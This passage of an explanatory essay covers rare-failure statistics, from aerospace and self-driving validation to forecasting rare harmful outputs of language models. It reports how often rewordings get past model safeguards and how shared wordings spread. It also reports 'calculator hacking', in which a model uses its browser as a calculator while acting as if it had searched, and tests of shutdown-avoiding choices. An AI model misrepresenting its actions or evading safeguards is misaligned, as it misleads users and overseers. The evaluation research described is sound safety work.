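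Choosing a high bound to be safe can also make a real problem look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for a rare genetic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be up to 0.023%, which put the chance that she was ill below 2%. With an informative prior, the chance was 5.3%. The high estimate of false positives had made her real illness look less likely. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming a high false-alarm rate for a safety monitor that has just raised its first alarm.

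### Software that must almost never fail

Aerospace engineers ran into the limits of testing decades before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

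Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). A system that just meets this requirement fails once every ten billion hours on average. Engineers testing a single copy would therefore wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

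Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The most troublesome bugs tend to show up first, and the rest are rare and hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one.

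Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the same program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But engineers can confirm independence only by looking for joint failures, which brings back the original problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once every 100,000 hours and fail together once every ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. Engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

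The same problem arises with layers of protection around an AI model. If the model produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 uses and a filter misses 1% of those answers, a harmful answer reaches users once in 100,000 uses. But if developers measured the 1% on ordinary harmful answers, and the unusual requests that fool the model also tend to fool the filter, harmful answers will reach users more often than that.

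Using Bayesian methods, Littlewood and Strigini found that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and the engineers had no useful prior knowledge, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. This is the same as the result for n = m, with hours in place of uses. Engineers would therefore need to observe a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

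They then asked what an engineer would have to believe before testing to give the program the same even chance of running for a million hours without failure after a clean test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must already believe that chance is 46%, and the test raises it only to 50%.

Developers can test AI models, unlike flight software, much faster than users send requests to any single copy. In July 2025, ChatGPT received about 29,000 prompts a second, so 300,000 test prompts would equal about ten seconds of its traffic. Butler and Finelli allow for programs that can be tested faster than they are used. A program that normally gets one input a day, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million years.

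But a person or program also has to judge every answer. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise about 30 false alarms in 300,000 tests. If the model's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the grader would catch at most about three real failures in those tests. If it also misses half of the harmful answers, a clean result provides only as much evidence as half as many perfectly graded tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

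### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the report was published.

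| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, to show a rate no higher than that of human drivers | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275-million-mile figure assumes that nobody dies during the test, which Kalra and Paddock acknowledge is optimistic. Cars as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing, and cars twice as safe would have only about a 22% chance. The same fleet would have to drive for about 500 years to have an 80% chance of showing a 20% reduction in deaths, if the reduction is real.

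Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that crashes might be the more important measure. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Bishop estimated the distance needed at about a million miles, or a year of driving for 100 cars at 10,000 miles each.

AI developers could likewise count milder, more frequent failures, such as answers that come close to being dangerous. This works only if they know the ratio of mild to serious failures. A self-driving car that has fewer minor crashes than a human driver might still have more deadly ones, for example if it brakes well in traffic but sometimes fails to recognise a pedestrian at night.

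### What other evidence can add

Engineers have evidence besides testing, but each kind has its own limits. One kind is a company's record with earlier products. If a development method has produced eight successful products out of eight, a uniform prior gives a 90% chance that the ninth will succeed, by the same formula with m = 8 and n = 1. Littlewood and Strigini consider even that optimistic, because it assumes the products are alike, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A mathematical proof can rule out certain errors, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not enough to show that software meets the most demanding requirements.

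Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their main conclusion still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so much of the doubt was now about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the engineers could recognise a wrong answer. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The lowest rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect.

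If they rewrote the earlier paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident engineers can be in a claim about reliability, since nobody can be certain that such a claim is true. They also say that good engineering practice and proofs are mostly evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no fault of the relevant kind and so can never fail in that way, even over a billion uses. They think engineers would benefit from treating this evidence that way, for example with systems that stay in use for a long time.

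How much a clean test adds to such a belief depends on the alternative. Suppose two developers each think there is a 50% chance that their model can't give the harmful answer. The first thinks that if it can, every failure rate is equally likely. After 1,000 clean tests, this developer should be 99.9% sure that a million uses will pass without a failure, because most of those rates would have produced a failure in the tests. The second thinks that if the model can fail, it does so once in 100,000 uses. The same tests should raise this developer's confidence only from 50% to 50.3%. For rare failures, the second view is usually closer to the truth.

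A language model generates its words partly at random, so it is hard to rule out a given answer. Actions are easier to rule out. For example, a model with no access to a payment system can't send money, however many times it runs.

Designers can also avoid having to prove an extremely low failure rate. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend building systems whose reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that engineers can't measure. Under British guidelines for nuclear power plants, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they added separate safety mechanisms.

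Official standards have tended to allow for the limits of testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but notes that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation guidelines that relied on good practice instead of setting a numerical target for software errors. They objected that this left the required failure rate in place without showing that anyone had met it.

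The debate about self-driving cars has moved in a similar direction. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that Kalra and Paddock asked the wrong question by treating miles driven as the only evidence. Nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so the post examines how much safe driving adds to those reasons. According to the post, though, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

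Kalra and Paddock suggested simulations, tests of difficult scenarios, pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise as they learn more. A pilot study limits the damage while providing evidence from real use. For the model in the example, a pilot of 300,000 uses would have a 95% chance of revealing the failure. It would also expose users to three harmful answers on average, so pilots are better suited to failures that people can correct than to failures that could kill. Researchers have also developed statistical methods that forecast rare failures from the outputs of a model that has not yet failed.

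### A form for reporting a rare failure

Readers who are told only that a model "passed all 1,000 tests" have to work out what this means for a million uses. The form below includes that calculation. The first column of figures shows what the developer in the example could honestly report. The other columns show how the figures would change if one test had failed, or if the developer somehow knew the true failure rate.

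| | No failures in 1,000 tests | One failure in 1,000 tests | True rate known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 1,000 | 1,000 | Not needed |
| Failures seen | 0 | 1 | Not needed |
| 95% interval for the failure rate | 0 to 0.3% | 0.0025% to 0.56% | Exactly 0.001% |
| Planned uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected failures, with range | 0 to 3,000 | 1,000 (25 to 5,600) | 10 (actual count usually 4 to 17) |
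| At-least-one probability | Anywhere from 0 to nearly 100% | Practically 100% | 99.995% |

In the two test columns, the expected number is given as a range because the failure rate is unknown. When the rate is known, the range reflects only chance and is much narrower. The count of planned uses should include only those in which the failure could occur.

A single failure in the tests settles the last line, because even at the lower end of the interval the model would fail about 25 times in a million uses, making at least one failure practically certain. With no failures, the developer can narrow the range in the last line only by running many more tests or by relying on other evidence, such as the informative prior based on earlier models. That prior gives 91%, and a developer who reports this figure should state the prior next to it.

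## Forecasting AI failures too rare to appear in tests

The probabilities behind a model's answers can show how close it came to failing, even when a test finds no failures. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one partly at random. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, use these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test.

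### From near misses to a forecast

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer sampled from the model for that query shows a given behaviour. A developer can estimate it by sampling many answers and calculating the fraction that show the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one particular harmful sentence, the developer can calculate the probability exactly by multiplying the model's probabilities for the sentence's tokens.

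In a large deployment, some queries will be riskier than any in the test. These steps predict how much riskier:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the survival probability, which is the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, it is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth highest.
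4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival probability against the score.
5. Extend the line to a survival probability of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest 1 in 10,000, with the other eight exactly on the line between them. The line then gives these values for the riskiest query:

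| Queries | Score | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

If the developer tries each of the 1,000 test queries once, the chance of seeing any failure is less than 0.2%. But the riskiest of 100,000 queries should fail about once in every 60 attempts. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the highest score, so the highest score grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, just as the longest losing streak does with the number of spins.

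The straight line also comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the longest streak. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the survival probability of high values falls exponentially, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expected this pattern partly by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink regularly as developers train it on more data. An analogy can't prove that the line continues beyond the test, so the method has to be judged by how accurately it predicts.

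They use the line to forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which is 1.7% for 100,000 queries in the example. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1.7%, it is 1 in 100,000. *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

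1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the at-least-one formula with a separate failure rate for each query. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, another model wrote 100,000 queries that might draw out the answer. The researchers divided these into sets of 100 to 1,000 queries for testing and sets of up to 90,000 to simulate deployment, so they could compare each forecast with the actual result. For aggregate risk, they drew queries repeatedly from the same pool to simulate deployments of up to 500,000. They mostly tracked the probability of one fixed harmful sentence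 or of a keyword in it, because a model can calculate these quickly.

For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to a bell curve through all the scores instead of a line through the top ten. These were the average errors, as factors:

| Quantity | Top-ten method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test queries) | 19 | 330 |

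(The averages are on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low.)

Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that share covers the same forecasts as the average in the table, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the average error fell from a factor of about 105 to about 22, but the log-normal fit hardly improved.

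Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The top-ten method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit in 72%. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would do so half the time, but the benchmark should be higher for this forecast. The method predicts the level that one query in n exceeds, and a set of n queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one above that level. Even a developer who knew the level exactly would therefore underestimate the riskiest query 63% of the time. Measured against 63% instead of 50%, the top-ten method is more biased toward overestimating risk, and the log-normal fit is less biased toward underestimating it.

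Two other experiments were closer to real use. In one, the researchers sampled whole answers from a Claude model and checked them for useful content, instead of tracking a fixed sentence. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. In the other, they varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model) and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit.

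Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the method. It assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. It also relies on only ten scores, so the choice of test queries can change the forecast a great deal. If the riskiest query in the example had an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the next eight lay on the new line, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18% instead of 1.7%. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Using 1,000 test queries to forecast failures across a billion real ones means extending the line a million-fold, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

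### Unequal and linked failure rates

The aggregate-risk formula allows each query its own failure rate but treats the answers as independent. Unequal rates and linked failures change the at-least-one probability in opposite directions. Take ten uses with an average failure rate of 10%, so that the expected number of failures is one:

| Failure rates | Expected failures | At-least-one probability | Average number of failures, if any |
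|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every use | 1 | 65.1% | 1.5 |
| 20% for five uses, 0% for the other five | 1 | 67.2% | 1.5 |
| Even odds of 20% for every use or 0% for every use | 1 | 44.6% | 2.2 |

Concentrating the risk in five queries slightly raises the chance of at least one failure, because series with several failures become a little rarer. In the extreme case, one query always fails and the other nine never do, so at least one failure is certain. When all the rates are small, the effect is tiny. A thousand uses, each with a 0.1% chance of failing, have a 63.2% chance of at least one failure. Concentrating the same risk in 100 of them, at 1% each, raises that chance only to 63.4%.

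The increase also depends on the set of queries being fixed. If each user picks a query at random from a large pool in which half the queries have a 20% chance of failing and half have no chance, every use has a 10% chance of failing, and the probability of at least one failure is again 65.1%.

In the last row, all ten uses share one unknown rate. Half the time there are no failures, and the other half there are two on average. At deployment scale this clustering matters much more than unequal rates. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that causes one failure in 10,000 uses, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw. Over a million uses the expected number of failures is 10, but there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about 100, so a developer who plans for ten is planning for an outcome that will almost never happen.

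AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, add another kind of link between failures because one mistake can lead to the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) models how reliably a system will handle n future tasks, assuming the tasks are independent. It excludes agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools, because those tasks are not independent.

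### Persistent users and new versions

Real users don't send each query once and stop. Someone who gets a refusal can ask again, so even a query with a low elicitation probability may eventually work. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models whose weights anyone can download. They recorded each model's single most likely answer and then drew 10,000 random answers to every request:

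| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models look equally safe in the first column but not in the second, so a developer can't use a test with one answer per request to measure how well a model withstands repeated attempts.

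An automatic judge classified answers as harmful or harmless. If it had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would have flagged at least one answer to 63% of completely safe requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers, though its error rate may have been higher for other models.

Users can also reword a request. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests, none intended to trick the model being tested. For one request for hateful material, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. If a user tries several wordings and keeps the one that works best, the relevant probability is the highest among those wordings rather than the average.

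Wordings that get past a model's safeguards also spread. Suppose one wording in 1,000 reliably works. If a million people choose their wordings at random, about 1,000 of them succeed. If one of them posts the wording online and 1% of the million copy it, another 10,000 succeed. No test on randomly chosen queries would reveal this increase, because the mix of queries changes as people learn what works on the model.

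Updates change a model's failure rates even when the queries stay the same. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, and an update halfway through a million uses raises that to once in 10,000, the expected number of failures is 55 instead of 10. Because the update affects every user at once, it creates shared uncertainty, which produces clusters of failures. Developers therefore need to repeat the forecast for each new version.

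### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Jones and colleagues mostly tracked fixed sentences because counting harmful answers is slow when they are rare. Importance sampling speeds up the count. The developer alters the model so that it fails often, then gives each failure less weight to compensate.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives it once in 10. The altered model gives the answer 1,000 times as often, so each occurrence counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. If it gives the answer 100 times in 1,000 attempts, the estimate is 100 × 1/1,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. The original model would probably not have given the answer at all in 1,000 attempts.

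The result can mislead if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original gives two kinds of harmful answer, each once in 20,000 attempts. The altered model gives the first kind once in 10 attempts but the second only once in a million. A sample of 1,000 will then usually contain about 100 answers of the first kind and none of the second, so the estimate is about half the true rate. About one such sample in 1,000 will include an answer of the second kind, which counts as 50 failures and raises the estimate to about 5%, 500 times the true rate. The average over many samples is right, but a developer who takes one sample will almost always get an underestimate.

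Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem on a small scale a few months before Jones and colleagues. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and counted it as a "failure" when a model ranked a chosen token first. They altered the inputs, not the models, to make this more likely. They used 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

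Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to rare cases, did less well but still beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in it because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. If a model scrambled its input with a secure cryptographic function, researchers could not find an input that produces a particular output, but they could still estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

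They acknowledged that single-token outputs are unrealistic, since a developer could filter them out. Their inputs were also strings of independently drawn tokens, unlike anything a user would write. Jones and colleagues instead studied whole sentences and natural queries.

Angell and colleagues later extended importance sampling to full answers by adjusting a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They count any harmful answer rather than one fixed sentence, which fills a gap in Jones and colleagues' method. They also used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrased requests to forecast the riskiest among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests had paraphrases in both groups,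 and the "unseen" queries were less new than real ones would be.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model directly, without needing initial examples of the failure. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For outputs containing particular tokens with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was over 800 times more efficient than direct counting, even with training included. The estimates are still rough. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. Both models are small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

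Which of these methods performs best can depend on how researchers score errors. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on the same small models Wu and Hilton had used. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no failures and gave an estimate of zero, which makes Wu and Hilton's score infinite. Wu and Hilton had avoided this with an adjustment that requires knowing the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's score stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own new method usually scored best when the two were treated as about equally bad, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were treated as much worse.

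### Estimates without access to the model's insides

The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues require a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts get an answer longer than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those get one longer than 2,000, and 10% of those get one longer than 4,000, then one prompt in 1,000 gets an answer longer than 4,000 tokens. At each stage, the program keeps the prompts that produced the longest answers and makes small changes to them to find more prompts that produce long answers.

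Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. Their approach needs a behaviour that varies by degree, such as answer length, so that the program can measure whether it is getting closer to that behaviour. Because the prompts come from a mathematical procedure and not from users, Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

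*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates tests on the kinds of input that a model tends to get wrong, then corrects the estimated failure rate for this uneven sampling. It reports a standard error of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail between 0.1% and 0.01% of the time. A developer who tested at random would need about 100 million tests to achieve that precision at a failure rate of 0.01%.

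### Replaying real conversations

A developer can measure a precise failure rate on chosen prompts without knowing how often users will send such prompts. OpenAI researchers have addressed this with tests based on real traffic, which they called "production evaluations" in a December 2025 post. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate their forecast was. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

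OpenAI's earlier tests used difficult prompts that had already caused trouble. In its safety report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". They can understate or overstate the rates in real traffic. For example, none of four successive models gave an extremist answer to the difficult prompts, but in real traffic they gave 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 such answers per 100,000 replies, respectively.

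Replaying conversations predicted changes between releases better than the difficult prompts did. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Models are also much less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of replayed conversations, the same as for real ones.

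For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of actual rates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for most of the rates that changed substantially. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

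They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. This mildly supports Jones and colleagues' assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same source, at least from one release to the next. But rates also drifted while a single model was in use. The typical variation within a deployment was larger than the typical change between models, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the system prompts during deployment.

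Researchers outside the company can use public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI found that the WildChat forecasts were weakest for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where current use differs most from the older conversations.

OpenAI has made the simulations part of its safety review before release, but they can't reliably detect the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. They could be confident of seeing ten cases only if the true rate was at least 1 in 35,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

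For such failures, they suggest deliberately choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that choice, which would apply importance sampling to real traffic. This still wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a new ability, such as using a tool that earlier models didn't have, if the old conversations give the model no reason to use that ability.

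## Whether AI safety evaluators make the same mistake

AI evaluators repeat the roulette player's mistake only if the two problems have the same mathematics, the same heuristic causes both errors, and evaluators rely on intuition instead of calculating. If different heuristics cause the errors, evaluators may still expect too few failures, but the research on streaks won't explain why. Evaluators who calculate can still be wrong, but only if they start from a bad estimate of the failure rate or model of how failures are related.

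The mathematics is largely the same, since a single failure is a streak of length one. The main difference is that an evaluator has to estimate p, which depends heavily on what people ask the model to do.

### Whether one heuristic explains both errors

The evidence for a shared heuristic is weak. Judging by resemblance best explains people's errors about streaks. But people who misjudge the chance of at least one failure use shortcuts, such as giving the risk for a single trial as their answer, that don't require a mental picture of a random series.

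Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people sets of three spinners, each partly black, and asked how likely all three arrows were to stop in the black. In one set each spinner was 12.6% black, so the correct answer was 0.2%. More than half of the participants at least once rated the combination as more likely than its least likely part. As a group, participants greatly overestimated the combined probabilities, and even those who never made that error overestimated the smallest ones.

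Losing six given spins of roulette is a combination of this kind. So is harm that occurs only if the model gives a dangerous answer, a filter misses it and the user acts on it. An evaluator who judged this chain the way Fischhoff's participants judged spinners would overestimate the risk of harm. So if we assume that evaluators think like gamblers, we can't predict from that assumption alone whether they will overestimate or underestimate the risk.

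### How to test evaluators directly

None of the experiments described so far tested AI evaluators. Their participants included students, schoolchildren, online workers and food court customers, so they can't show whether people who assess AI systems for a living make the same errors.

A direct test of evaluators would have to separate two mistakes. Two evaluators could each see a model pass 1,000 tests and put the chance of at least one failure in a million uses at 1%, but for different reasons. One thinks the model fails once in 100,000 uses. That rate implies a 99.995% chance of at least one failure, so this evaluator has failed to allow for the number of uses. The other thinks the model fails once in 100 million uses. This evaluator's arithmetic is right, but 1,000 clean tests aren't enough evidence for such a low rate.

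Researchers could tell them apart by adapting Fischhoff's questionnaire. Participants judged 12 sets of spinners one at a time, then estimated how many of the 12 would come up all black and how likely it was that at least one would. (The correct answers are about 0.57 and 45%.) Fischhoff could compare these answers with the correct ones and with those implied by each participant's estimates for the individual sets. Researchers could similarly ask evaluators for a failure rate, an expected number of failures and the probability of at least one failure, then check whether the answers are consistent with one another.

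They could ask the same questions of the language models that developers now use to review test results. A model that answered wrongly might still be a good reviewer, because deciding whether one transcript shows a failure doesn't require estimating cumulative risk. It would be a worse choice for writing managers' summary of what to expect after release.

### Experts in other fields

People trained in statistics can still make errors about samples. For their 1971 article on the law of small numbers, Tversky and Kahneman gave questionnaires to psychologists at meetings of the American Psychological Association and the Mathematical Psychology Group. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had produced a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). The psychologists estimated the chance that results from 10 new people, analyzed separately, would be significant on a one-tailed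 test.

The median answer was 85%. If the true effect is as large as the one observed, a group half the size should give a z of about 2.23/√2, or 1.58, on average. That is just short of the 1.645 needed for significance, so the chance of a significant result is a little under one half, and Tversky and Kahneman put it at 48%. Only 9 of the 84 respondents gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

Another question described a student who had tested 40 animals and, among many analyses, found one surprising, highly significant result (t = 2.70). Of 75 respondents, 66 advised repeating the study, and the median suggestion was to use 20 animals. The psychologists then learned that the student had repeated the study with 20 animals and found a weaker effect in the same direction, which was not significant (t = 1.24). The most common advice, from 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference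 between the two groups. But halving the number of animals would reduce t to about 1.9 even if the effect were just as strong, and chance could easily explain why the second study found only about two-thirds of the original effect.

AI developers can make the same mistake. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 prompts, 37% of tests with 1,000 prompts will show no failure. A developer who sees a failure, changes the model and then sees no failures in a second test may conclude that the change worked, but the unchanged model would also have passed that test more than a third of the time.

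The survey shows that experts can trust small samples too much when they answer from intuition. It didn't cover how a known risk builds up over many trials. The respondents were filling in a questionnaire at a conference, while an evaluator preparing a safety report has time and a computer. The nearest evidence on cumulative risk is the Niigata study, in which about 90% of the more educated participants still underestimated it, but they weren't experts in risk.

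Space Shuttle experts gave estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that differed by a factor of 1,000. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that the estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from the working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

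The 24 successful flights before the accident were too few to show whether the risk of failure per flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. There was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed at the higher risk, and success was almost certain at the lower one. NASA managers who took the clean record as proof of safety made the same mistake as a developer who concludes from a few hundred clean prompts that p is close to zero.

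However, the dispute was about the risk per flight, not how that risk accumulates. A manager who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 would have been right to expect no losses over the shuttles' 135 flights, because the chance of even one would have been about 0.1%. At 1 in 100, the chance would have been 74%, and NASA lost two shuttles. Feynman used accumulation to show that the low figure was implausible, since it implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He suggested two explanations for the figure, neither of which depends on managers misunderstanding chance. Either they wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they sincerely believed the number because they were out of touch with their engineers.

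### What developers publish

If evaluators neglected the number of uses, we might expect them to publish failure rates without saying how many failures those rates imply. Developers often publish rates alone, but they could do so for several reasons.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users and messages that show signs of mental distress. It contains no headcounts. The technology site The Decoder worked them out by assuming 800 million weekly users:

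| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

(The categories overlap, and the message figure in the second row also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

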